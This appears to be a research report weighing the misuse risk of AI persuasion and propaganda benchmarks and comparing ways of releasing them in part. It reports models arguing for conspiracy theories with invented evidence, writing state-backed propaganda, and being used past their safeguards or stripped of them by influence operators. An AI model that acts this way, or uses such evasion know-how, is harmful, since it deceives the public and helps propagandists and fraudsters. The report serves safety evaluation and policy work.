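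In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7. This would encourage a fraudster, although giving up to £1 to a famous charity is much easier than sending savings to a stranger.

Those conversations concerned ordinary policies and a real charity. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can also spread falsehoods. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when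 it argued against. Removing the safeguards made little difference, since the ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and followed the instruction to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

Newer models varied more. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.0 points even when it was told to raise it. It argued for the theory in 21.4% of conversations, argued against it in 62.5% and refused to take part in 15.6%.

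A developer can therefore build a model that resists this use. Simply instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left its arguments against conspiracies about as effective. But anyone running an open-weight model can leave that instruction out.

After a second conversation that corrected the model's claims, participants also believed the theory less than they had at the start. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to draft a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. Arguments against the theory changed these responses a great deal, but arguments for it had little effect. An influence operation that needs its audience to share a story may therefore gain less from a persuasive chatbot than the changes in private belief suggest.

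### What models agree to write

A persuasive model is of little use to a propagandist if it refuses the work. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models accept it. Each week, the researchers take 50 new claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources and ask 17 models to write social media posts supporting them. The prompts range from a plain request to one that gives the model the role of a news influencer, and none mentions propaganda. Another model then judges whether each answer repeats the claim, exaggerates it, tones it down or leaves it out. The scores exclude claims that a fact-check found to be true.

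The table shows some of the results from July 2026. For comparison, the last column shows how often the same models wrote posts about uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics.

| Model | Repeated or exaggerated the state-backed claim | Wrote about an uncontroversial fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 88% |
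| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.7% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5% | 91% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 78.3% | 97% |
| Ministral, 14 billion parameters | 90.7% | 96% |

The plain request worked best, so an operator does not need clever wording. The three Ministral models exaggerated the claim in more than 60% of their answers, often with invented details. GPT-5.6 Sol never exaggerated it and toned it down about a third of the time. Some of the low scores reflect caution about politics in general, since Claude Haiku 4.5 also failed to write a straightforward post for 30% of the harmless facts.

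The best model also depends on whose propaganda it is. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for about 96% of the uncontroversial facts but only 18% of well-documented facts critical of China. All the requests were in English, and the benchmark measured only whether models would write the posts, not whether anyone would believe them. Publishing this benchmark gives state propagandists almost nothing, since the claims came from their own outlets.

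Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026), in *Beyond Spam Bots*, a study from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, tried harder to get round the safeguards of eight models. Their prompts produced misinformation 5.75% of the time from Claude 4 Sonnet, 17% from GPT-5, 71.25% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.25% from DeepSeek-R1. An open model with its safeguards removed reached 80%, only slightly more than DeepSeek-R1. The difference was much larger for requests about crime, weapons and self-harm, where the open model reached 74.5% and DeepSeek-R1 30.5%. An operator who wants only misinformation can often use a permissive model without removing its safeguards.

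In the same study, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe an automated seven-day campaign against heart medication that reached more than 85,000 people, 347 of whom repeated its talking points. They give no method or source for these figures, so the figures are poor evidence of what such a system can achieve.

People who want a model without safeguards can download one that someone else has modified. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 online repositories of such models. In its tests, unmodified open-weight models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and the modified ones complied far more often.

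### What real operators use

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. Governments, state media, marketing firms and an exiled opposition movement were behind them. They mostly used Claude to edit, translate and write code for work they had already planned.

Several operators supplied the local knowledge themselves. A company in Istanbul used census data, election results and millions of voter records to build a system for targeting Malaysian voters, covering all 222 constituencies and their disputes over race, religion and royalty. People linked to the exiled Iranian opposition had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist so that it could imitate him in live conversations with his contacts. In a separate surveillance case, a Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to approach possible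 informants in Syrian dialect and to check that the messages sounded right. Cultural benchmarks contain very little of this information, and none of these operators had to train a model to use it.

The operations were much better at producing text than at finding readers. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, most of which drew little visible response. One man in rural Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce at least 1,500 false headlines in Bengali for livestreams, but Anthropic found no sign that they had spread beyond a limited set of channels. The operations with the widest real audiences already had broadcasters, such as a pro-Russian radio station in the Central African Republic.

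Refusals slowed some operators down. Claude refused to help the Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic name real people as militants, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But a refusal may only lead an operator to use another company's model, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operators use different models for different stages.

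An operator can avoid refusals and account bans by running a model privately. The Russian network CopyCop, for example, very likely uses uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 to rewrite news articles with a pro-Russian slant, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). The network set up more than 300 fake websites in 2025, most of them posing as local news outlets. Its operator, John Mark Dougan, is an American living in Moscow, and Russian military intelligence reportedly helps to pay for his servers.

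These models work badly. Some published articles still contain the model's remarks about its own limits or its requests for clearer instructions. Recorded Future suspects that removing the safeguards also made the models worse at following instructions. A state-funded network was still using small, error-prone models in 2025, which weakens the assumption that well-funded operators always have the best technology.

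At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on. He complained that existing models were biased against Russia, and he wanted training data that would change their viewpoint. A persuasion benchmark with arguments on many sides would not have served that purpose well.

Fraudsters also rely on commercial models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance and investment scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. One group looked for American men in their forties who worked in medicine, then replied to the men's posts about golf. Other fraudsters buy access to models without safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes criminal services built on such models, and Cato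 Networks (2025) investigated Nytheon AI, a platform whose operators had repackaged several open models to make them easy to use.

Neither Anthropic's accounts of the nine influence operations nor Recorded Future's account of CopyCop mentions training on a published benchmark. This is only weak evidence that nobody does it. AI companies can see what people do on their own services, but not what an operator does when fine-tuning an open-weight model on private machines. Investigators can seldom tell from finished text which model wrote it, let alone what data that model was trained on. Recorded Future could narrow CopyCop's model down to two likely candidates only because the operators had left in the model's stray remarks and had discussed and shown parts of their system in public.

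The documented cases are better evidence of what operators can do without a benchmark. In these cases, operators used prompts and their own files to produce fluent text, local detail and imitations of real people. Most of them lacked an audience, which a benchmark cannot provide.

### Persuasion in experiments and in public

How much AI persuasion matters is disputed, because experiments have found large effects but real operations have reached small audiences. Felix Simon and co-authors argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Experiments since then have shown that models can persuade people, but the participants were paid to read and reply.

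Hackenburg and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They add that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more than skill for mass persuasion. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

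On the other hand, an effect of 1.9 points many months after a single conversation is hard to dismiss as politeness towards the researchers. The human persuaders' effect had disappeared by then. The donation experiment also showed that models can change what people do with their money, at least immediately. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and political campaigns have started using AI to hold text conversations with voters. A campaign or company with an established channel would already have an audience.

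Recorded Future finds that CopyCop's stories regularly attract real readers and have at times entered mainstream political debate, which appears to contradict the view that these operations rarely reach anyone. But the stories that spread are mostly fabricated scandals with fake witnesses and videos, and friendly influencers promote them. The articles the network generates with Llama models mainly make its websites look like working newsrooms. More persuasive articles would probably add little to the network's influence, because few people visit the sites to read them.

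The experimental results are therefore a reasonable guide to what happens once someone is in a long conversation with a model, but not to how many such conversations an operator can start. Fraud depends less on mass reach, because a scammer can profit from a handful of victims. The OpenAI cases also show that fraudsters already know how to find people and start talking to them. Better persuasion may therefore matter more to fraudsters than to propagandists.

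### An estimate of marginal risk

The marginal benefit of training data to an operator is the persuasive effect they can achieve with it minus the best they could achieve without it. The 2025 British experiment on imitation and selection gives rough values for both. A reward model raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, equal to or slightly above GPT-4o's.

| Operator | Best effect without the data | Effect of the small model with the data | Gain |
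|---|---|---|---|
| Can run only the small model | About 6 points | About 9 points | About 3 points |
| Can also use GPT-4o | About 9 points or slightly less | About 9 points | Close to zero |

The gain from a typical benchmark would probably be smaller than the 3 points, because a benchmark would offer far less data than the reward model learned from. The same method added only 0.63 points when used with models that AI companies had fully trained.

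The baseline has risen since then. In the debater experiments, commercial models given only a prompt moved people by about 14 points. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the conversations were longer and the debaters had picked issues they thought they could argue well. But it suggests that an operator who can use a current commercial model would be less persuasive if they switched to a specially trained small model from 2024.

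Some operators cannot use commercial models reliably, or choose not to, because companies ban their accounts, models refuse some requests, and anything they type may end up in a threat report. These barriers are far from complete. The Iranian state-aligned operators in Anthropic's report used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location. Still, CopyCop shows that some operators prefer to run their own models, and published data could matter to them.

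Training data would help these operators only if it improved on the best open-weight model they can already run. If a newer model reaches 9 points after a simple instruction, data that would bring an old model up to 9 wouldn't help them. Judging by the 0.63-point result, improvements to the newer model may be small, although nobody has repeated the experiment with the open-weight models of late 2026. Training data could become valuable again if it made an open-weight model clearly more persuasive than anything an operator can rent.

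A gain of 3 points is an average, which could come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a long way. It does not mean that 3 people in 100 change sides, since someone who goes from 20 to 23 still disagrees. If the gain fades as fast as the rest of the effect, a little over 1 point of the 3 would remain after a month at the rate measured in the British experiment, and less than half a point would remain after most of a year at the rate in the debater study.

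Training the small model helps an operator as much as a 50% larger audience would. Suppose 10,000 people have a full conversation with the untrained model and each shifts by 6 points, for a total of 60,000. Training the model would raise the total to 90,000, but so would 5,000 more conversations with the untrained model. Training therefore adds a lot to a campaign that already talks to millions of people, but almost nothing to a network of fake accounts that nobody answers.

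No similar calculation is possible for fraud, because no trial has measured how much a fraud benchmark improves a model's success with real victims.

Researchers have differed on how much to release of their conversations with real people. Hackenburg and colleagues published their code, their numerical data and 24 example conversations. They withheld the other transcripts under a UK AI Security Institute policy, partly for privacy and partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a persuasive model. Costello and colleagues put their conversations about conspiracy theories online for anyone to browse.

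## Ways of releasing a benchmark in part

Authors can release a benchmark in part by attaching conditions to the data, leaving some of it out, or keeping the data private and doing the scoring themselves.

The table lists eight arrangements from most to least open and shows whether someone who ignores rules could still use the three training routes under each one.

| Arrangement | Imitating examples | Learning from ratings | Practising against a grader |
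|---|---|---|---|
| Full release with a warning | Open | Open | Open |
| Restrictive licence | Open | Open | Open |
| Gated access | Closed until a copy leaks | Closed until a copy leaks | Closed until a copy leaks |
| Some fields withheld | Closed if answers are withheld | Closed if ratings are withheld | Closed if the grader is withheld |
| Private test set | Closed for private items | Closed for private items | Closed for private items |
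| Hashed answers | Closed unless someone guesses the answers | Closed unless someone guesses the answers | Slowed |
| Scoring run by the authors | Closed | Closed | Slowed if submissions are limited |
| Results only | Closed | Closed | Closed |

"Closed" means only that the release does not supply the material. A trainer may still find it elsewhere or rebuild it.

### Full release with a warning

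ManBench, by Xu and colleagues, contains 4,838 multiple-choice questions and a set of conversations in which AI agents try to give another agent a false memory. In some conversations, one agent states a wrong answer and the others support it by inventing details, using expert jargon or pretending to doubt it before agreeing. Under this pressure, GPT-5's error rate rose from 17.6% to 41.6%. The researchers published the code and data so that others could develop defences, and asked people not to train models on the persuasive false stories.

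Anyone can ignore the request, and a strict reading of it could deter defenders. Xu and colleagues themselves fine-tuned a Llama model on examples of resisting false stories. The share of its correct answers that other agents could overturn fell from 99.5% to 18.2%. The model also began to reject true information from other agents, until the researchers added examples of accepting good advice. Publication still seems reasonable, because the benchmark measures whether stories mislead models and contains no evidence about what persuades people.

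*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) includes 585 harmful requests about subjects such as propaganda, censorship and surveillance. The requests are on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data, and are solely for safety evaluation, according to the paper. They are published without answers, but a misuser can easily get them from a permissive model. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, fulfilled 59% of the propaganda requests without any attempt to get round its safeguards, while Claude Sonnet 4 fulfilled 5%. Publishing the requests lets any developer repeat this comparison on a new model and adds little risk.

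Full release can also ruin a benchmark quickly, because models train on its published tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a programming test as increasingly contaminated in this way 18 months after the company published it, and recommends a different test.

### Marker strings

Authors who publish everything can make accidental training on their benchmark less likely by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to its files. Developers who collect text from the web can then search for the string and discard every document that contains it. The best-known canary string comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Many later benchmarks included it in their own strings so that a filter for the BIG-bench string would remove them too.

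It is unclear how well canary strings keep benchmarks out of training data. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string, as several older models could, so their developers evidently did not remove every document containing it. The models may not have trained on the benchmark itself, because blog posts about AI evaluation also quote the string. Google has confirmed that it does not filter on such strings and uses other methods to find benchmark data.

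*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a filter that needs no marker because it looks for short runs of text that a training document shares with a benchmark item. It misses paraphrased or translated items. The developers scanned their data for 208 benchmarks but, to protect their own scores, removed matches only for the 18 whose results they report. Any persuasion benchmark outside the 18 would have stayed in the training data.

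Better filters would still not prevent deliberate misuse, because a propagandist can delete the marker string. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that these strings also fail when a developer wants to train on a test to raise its model's score.

### Restrictive licences

A licence turns the authors' request into a legal condition. For *CultureScope*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 11,962 pieces of knowledge about Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures and used them to generate about 44,000 questions. The licence allows research use only, and users must agree not to use the data for spreading misinformation, cultural discrimination or automated decisions in sensitive areas such as hiring and immigration. The data files are on GitHub, and the researchers do not explain how they would detect a breach.

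A licence is better suited to controlling commercial training, such as tuning a sales assistant on a persuasion benchmark, than to stopping propagandists. Companies have more reason to fear a lawsuit than propagandists who work under false names. A licence that bans commercial training could prevent some harm even if it stops no determined criminals.

Research-only terms can also exclude people with good purposes. A health service might want to use cultural records to improve its chatbot's advice, and a small company might want examples of manipulation to build a filter. Authors can reduce this problem by prohibiting specific harmful uses instead of all commercial ones.

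Someone who rejected CultureScope's terms could also rebuild the data. Zhang and colleagues extracted the knowledge automatically from cultural websites and Google search results, using a method they designed to work for any culture.

### Gated access

With gated access, people have to apply before they receive the data. For *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024), Zugecova, Macko and colleagues had six models write 2,268 news articles supporting false stories. Most of the articles were aimed at groups such as students, parents or rural residents. The researchers provide the articles on request for non-commercial research, and recipients may not pass them on.

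These articles are useful to defenders. Three detection programs caught an average of 90.9% of the articles written for no particular audience and 87.7% of those written using a detailed description of one. The best program caught 99.6% in both cases. Other researchers need the articles to find out why the weaker programs did worse.

Access to *CuRSE-Bench* is more tightly restricted. For this benchmark, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) wrote 10,709 prompts for image generators. Each describes a scene that looks ordinary in most of the world but is offensive in a particular culture, for example because it contains an insulting gesture or a political code. The material is sensitive because safety filters miss it. In tests of five image generators on some of the prompts, 96.3% got past both the text and image filters.

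Applicants must be identifiable researchers at institutions the authors have vetted, and must sign an agreement to use the data for safety evaluation. The licence forbids using the data to train generative models, harass people, or target individuals or communities.

Requiring people to apply for access can stop casual misusers and those who will not give their names, but it delays honest researchers and may exclude those without a recognised institution, including independent fact-checkers in the places a cultural benchmark describes. Someone also has to judge applications for years after the project's funding has ended. If one approved user passes on a copy, the application process no longer protects the benchmark.

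### Are licences and gates enforced?

There is very little evidence that restricting a benchmark to approved users keeps out people who would do harm. Jang and colleagues and Zugecova and colleagues set out their access conditions in detail but do not report how many people applied, how many they refused or whether anyone broke the terms. Neither group describes audits of approved users.

Enforcement would be difficult even for authors with time and money. They would have to discover that a model had been trained on their data, identify who trained it and then take action, possibly in another country. They would have almost nothing to examine if the model ran on a private computer. Giving each recipient a slightly different copy might help them trace a leak, but only after the data was out.

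Indirect evidence suggests that voluntary requests are a weak safeguard. Large developers have not consistently acted on marker strings, even though ignoring them can undermine their own test results. Identity checks also have limits, as Anthropic found when Iranian state-aligned operators used foreign phone numbers to access its models. A vetted university address is harder to fake than a phone number, but a state agency can recruit someone who has one.

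Gated access can still be worthwhile if it delays people or makes some give up. It is most useful for data that would be expensive to collect again, such as thousands of conversations with recorded changes of opinion. If a commercial model can regenerate the data in an afternoon, gating creates work for applicants and authors and provides almost no protection.

### Withholding the most useful fields

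Authors can also remove the parts most useful for misuse, but they first have to decide which kind of misuse concerns them. Zugecova and colleagues considered publishing their prompts without the articles, or the articles without the prompts. They judged the prompts more dangerous because someone could reuse them to produce other false stories with minimal effort, so they withheld the prompts and the code that generated the articles. Their institution's ethics board approved the decision.

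Withholding the prompts makes it harder to misuse a commercial model but does not block any of the three training routes, because the articles are what a model could be trained to imitate. Withholding them is still defensible, since known propagandists mostly rely on prompts. But the protection is probably small, because the paper explains what information the prompts contained and describes the target groups, and in InfoOps Bench a plain request for propaganda worked better than an elaborate one.

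In CuRSE-Bench, Jang and colleagues withhold two fields from any public preview. One explains why a scene is harmful in the target culture, and the other rates how hard the harm is to detect. Approved researchers receive both, but nobody receives the generated images.

The researchers accept that their benchmark contains no new harmful facts. Each item is based on at least two documented sources, such as databases of hate symbols, court cases and academic studies. But they argue that a set of thousands of ready-to-use prompts built from these scattered facts, sorted by region and type of harm and rated for difficulty, is "itself a new artifact" that could make it easier to produce images that evade moderation. They distinguish between explaining a few symbols in a paper, which readers need to judge the work, and supplying a key to all 10,709 prompts.

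This argument qualifies the common defence that a dataset is harmless because its contents are already public. A person can find one hate symbol in a public database in minutes, but would need much longer to collect thousands across six regions and check them with native speakers. The argument is stronger for CuRSE-Bench than for collections of etiquette, because CuRSE-Bench covers religious offence, political codes and ethnic insults, which are closer to the local grievances a propagandist would want to exploit.

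Organising facts adds less risk when a model can do the same work. Language models drafted the knowledge base entries and the prompts, though people checked them. A model may also reconstruct some of the missing explanations. Jang and colleagues asked a model to score how harmful each scene was from 0 to 10. Its average score was 7.74 with information about the target region and 6.92 without it. They had told the model which type of harm to look for, so its score without regional information overstates what it would notice unaided. Even so, removing a field protects only the content that a strong model cannot supply.

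Withholding only the ratings from a persuasion dataset removes the data needed to train a reward model, but people can still train a model to imitate the arguments. If only the arguments are withheld, no one can tell what the ratings refer to. A published simulator can remain useful even when both the arguments and the ratings are withheld.

### Private test sets and public methods

A private test set goes further than removing fields, because outsiders never see most of the items. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content consists of the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking an answer and the formula for the final score. The design covers what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

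The aim here is to keep scores accurate, not to prevent misuse. In one case cited as evidence, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older answers. A second argument, from economic theory, is that developers who do not know exactly how an evaluator will measure their models have less reason to optimise for one narrow test and more reason to improve the models generally.

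Truong and colleagues model this approach on the SAT, an American university admissions test. Its publisher guards the questions but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI tests are harder to keep secret because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every question in full and can store it, whereas a student remembers only a few. Truong and colleagues therefore advise authors to replace private questions regularly or limit how often a model is tested on them.

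This division suits persuasion benchmarks. Authors can publish the questionnaire, the way they recruited readers, the formula for measuring attitude change and the agreement between raters, while withholding the arguments and individual ratings. A wealthy propagandist could still repeat the method with new participants, but people who cannot afford that would gain much less.

However, outsiders have to trust whoever holds the private items. For example, the company Scale AI runs a set of private tests called SEAL and also sells training data to model developers. Its customers' training data may therefore resemble the hidden tests, and other researchers cannot inspect the questions to check.

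Truong and colleagues discuss objections from supporters of full openness and of full secrecy. Supporters of openness say that hidden items favour insiders, and that authors can deal with memorisation by continually adding new questions. New questions may keep a programming test useful, but they do not reduce the misuse of persuasion data, because old arguments and ratings remain available for training. Supporters of secrecy consider an honest score more important than allowing others to reproduce it, but without an outside check nobody can tell whether the score is honest.

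### Hashed answers

In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed a way to let anyone mark a model's answers without publishing the correct ones. It uses a hash function, which turns text into a string of characters. Computing a text's hash is easy, but recovering the text from its hash is practically impossible except by guessing. Websites use the same method to check passwords without storing them.

The method has five steps.

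1. Several experts write questions with short, exact answers. They hash each answer together with its question and send the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts hash their own answers and return them, leaving blank any question they cannot answer.
3. The auditor keeps the questions that enough experts answered and on which their hashes agree. The auditor never sees a readable answer.
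4. The auditor publishes the questions and the hashes of the agreed answers.
5. A developer puts a question to a model, hashes the model's answer with the question and compares the result with the published hash. A match means that the answer is correct.

Someone who wants the answers can hash one guess after another until a hash matches. Bricman therefore recommends a deliberately slow hash function, which takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary computer. A developer checking one answer waits only that minute, but an attacker has to wait that long for every guess. Including the question in the hash prevents the attacker from using one table of hashed answers for every question.

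If there are N possible answers, each hash takes t minutes and the attacker has c processor cores, trying every answer takes about

N × t ÷ c minutes.

With t = 1, the longest search for one answer takes the following time.

| Possible answers | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 200 (such as a list of countries) | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1 million | About 1.9 years | About 17 hours |

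On average, the attacker finds the answer about halfway through the list of possible answers. The attacker has to start again for every question, so a benchmark with 500 questions and a million possible answers to each would take up to 347 days to crack on 1,000 cores. A short list of possible answers offers almost no protection, so the method is unsuitable for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

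A language model can shorten a long list of possible answers by ranking the most likely ones. If the correct answer is among the model's first 100 guesses, one core finds it in at most 100 minutes, and 1,000 cores can check the first 100 guesses for all 500 questions in about 50 minutes. Bricman acknowledges this weakness but argues that a model able to narrow the search so far already has some of the knowledge. Hashing protects fewer answers as models improve.

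Bricman also expected hashing to hinder training by practice, because a model gets no credit for an answer that is nearly correct. This is a weaker obstacle than it seemed in 2023, since developers now successfully train models by rewarding only correct answers. The slow hash adds computation to practice only until the trainer finds the correct answer and can compare new answers with it directly.

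### Why hashing does not suit persuasion

Changing a single letter produces a completely different hash, so the method requires one exact answer, which persuasion tasks do not have. Two arguments for opening a library on Sundays can be equally convincing without sharing a sentence, and hashing them does not reveal whether either would change a reader's mind.

Hashing the ratings would not help either. On a scale from 1 to 7, a reader's attitude change can take only 13 values, from −6 to +6. At one minute per value, one processor core could try them all in 13 minutes. Many cultural benchmarks have the same problem, because trying every answer to a question with four options takes at most four minutes.

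The method also leaves the questions readable. In some benchmarks, the question itself reveals the dangerous information, for example by identifying a little-known dispute that could set two communities against each other. Bricman warns that even a vague question can draw attention to a harmful idea, and that hiding the answer may make people more curious. He suggests adding less sensitive questions as decoys, but these make the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% while failing every sensitive question, or 10% while answering them all correctly.

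The method does not stop a developer from lying about the result. It works best for a company that wants to know what its own model can do, and on questions with obscure factual answers. Few questions in persuasion or fraud benchmarks have such answers.

### Scoring run by the authors

Authors can keep the whole benchmark private and test other people's models themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology does this for face recognition. Companies submit their software, and the institute runs it on secret images and publishes detailed results. According to Truong and colleagues, people trust the results partly because the institute is a government body with no commercial stake in them.

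Testing a company's large language model on a benchmark's private questions usually requires one side to trust the other. The company can hand over its model, which it may regard as its most valuable secret, or the benchmark's developers can send their questions to the company's servers. A third party trusted by both could hold the model and the questions, run the test and delete everything afterwards, but someone would have to pay for this and verify the deletion.

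Running a persuasion test is especially expensive because it requires new participants for each model. University groups could seldom afford this for every developer who asked. Using a simulated reader instead would make testing cheap, but a developer could then use the scoring service to train a model, by submitting many versions and keeping whichever scored best.

Reporting only a total score does not fully hide which answers are correct. Bricman points out that someone can change one answer, submit the test again and see whether the total changes. For a test with 200 fixed questions, one initial submission and 200 single changes could reveal which of the original answers were correct. Authors can prevent this by limiting each applicant to a few submissions, but they then need to know who the applicants are.

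### Results only

Publishing only the results gives people no arguments, ratings or simulator to train a model with, but it also prevents outside researchers from looking for mistakes, repeating the analysis or testing the next model in the same way.

It also makes selective reporting hard to notice, because readers who see one final score cannot tell how many others there were. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, and published only the strongest result. A company reporting on its own persuasion tests could instead publish only the result that looked least dangerous.

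Authors can make such results more credible by stating in advance which models they will test and how they will calculate the score. They can also give the full data in confidence to a second research group with no stake in the outcome, which can check the calculation and publish its own verdict.

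## What conferences, industry bodies and governments ask

Researchers present many new benchmarks at academic conferences, which may not let an author withhold part of a benchmark. Some conferences enforce their rules on publishing data more strictly than their rules on misuse. Most guidance from industry bodies and governments is for companies that build models.

### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a completed checklist with every paper. Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) includes its completed checklist. Two of the checklist's questions concern misuse.

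Under the question on broader impacts, authors state whether their paper discusses both the good and the bad effects the work could have on society. The examples of harm include disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance. Authors should point out any direct path to a harmful use but need not speculate about remote ones. For instance, a paper on a better image generator should mention faked pictures, but a paper on a general method for training networks faster need not. By this standard, a paper introducing a dataset of rated arguments should discuss propaganda, while one introducing a quiz about table manners needs much less discussion of harm.

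The question on safeguards applies only to data or models with "a high risk for misuse", a phrase the checklist does not define. Its examples are language models, image generators and scraped datasets. A set of arguments that researchers commissioned and volunteers rated is none of these, so an author could answer "not applicable" in good faith. Suggested safeguards include usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters. The checklist says effective safeguards are difficult to provide and asks authors to make their best effort.

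DIBench tests whether deceptive text or images on a phone screen can steer an AI agent towards the wrong product. Hu and colleagues answered "yes" to both questions. Most of their safeguards protected people during the research: the team altered only screenshots of commercial apps, published nothing on live platforms, bought nothing and collected no private data. For the release, they mention documentation and a statement that the benchmark is for measurement and defence. Neither limits who can download the benchmark or what they can train on it. That may be reasonable for material that targets AI agents, but it means a "yes" does not show that researchers restricted access or use.

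Other benchmark authors offered more safeguards in 2026. Xu and colleagues promised to review the dual-use risks of their rental-scam conversations before releasing them. Jang and colleagues restricted CuRSE-Bench, their collection of culturally offensive image prompts, to vetted researchers. Any of these precautions would count as a "yes" on the checklist, although they are very different.

### What happens to a weak answer

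NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its guidelines that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harm. This removes one incentive to hide risks, but it also means a vague paragraph about misuse will rarely lead reviewers to reject a paper they otherwise like.

At NeurIPS, a reviewer can refer a paper for ethics review only if it seems to raise an issue under the conference's code of ethics and the reviewer cannot judge the severity or suggest a remedy. Under the code in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, researchers should communicate whether their approach could help someone commit fraud, impersonate public figures or influence political processes. Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but cannot reject it. The program chairs can reject it in extreme cases, and they can revoke publication later if the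 authors broke the code.

Authors who introduce a dataset must also supply a file in a standard format called Croissant, which describes the data so that software can read it. In its hosting guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) lists the required fields. One covers social impact, including risks of misuse and any measures against them. Another covers limitations, where authors should list uses they advise against. For a persuasion benchmark, these could include training models on the data.

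Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) warn in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that reviewers will see a flag on any dataset submission without this metadata. An automated report checks that the fields are present, but individual reviewers judge the content, so noticing a poor argument depends on them. Placeholder text can lead to rejection without full review, while authors can usually correct an unclear answer during the discussion with reviewers.

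### When a conference requires publication

NeurIPS has much firmer rules on access for its separate evaluations and datasets track. Its call for papers requires the data and code for every accepted paper to be public by the deadline for the final version (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors who keep a dataset private after acceptance may have their paper removed from the conference and its proceedings.

In its answers to common questions, NeurIPS (2026) allows gated access on the track if it is necessary for the public good, and gives sensitive medical data as the example. The application procedure must already be established, be open to a large section of the public, give access quickly and come with a guarantee that it will be maintained for many years. The organisers describe gating as an exceptional measure, and authors who misuse it risk rejection without review.

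It is unclear whether a persuasion dataset would qualify for the exception. The exception seems to extend beyond medical privacy, because the reviewing guidelines give a child-safety dataset without suitable gating as an example of a paper to refer for ethics review. But CuRSE-Bench might not meet the openness requirement, since only researchers at vetted institutions can apply for access. Researchers who email their data on request would also have difficulty, because the track requires that reviewers be able to get the data without asking the lead researcher personally.

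Authors may keep a private test set, but the public part of the dataset has to be the paper's main contribution. Someone who collected 10,000 rated conversations and wanted to publish only 24 would therefore struggle to present the work as a new dataset. They could instead submit it as a study of persuasion, with the findings as the main contribution. The main NeurIPS track encourages but does not always require authors to release code and data.

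Unlike datasets, benchmarks that consist only of a program, such as a game between a con artist and a simulated victim, are exempt from the rule requiring a Croissant file and therefore need no entry on social impact. Their authors still have to complete the checklist and release the code when they submit the paper. The exemption leaves a gap, because a simulator can be just as useful for training as a dataset.

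### How the ACL conferences differ

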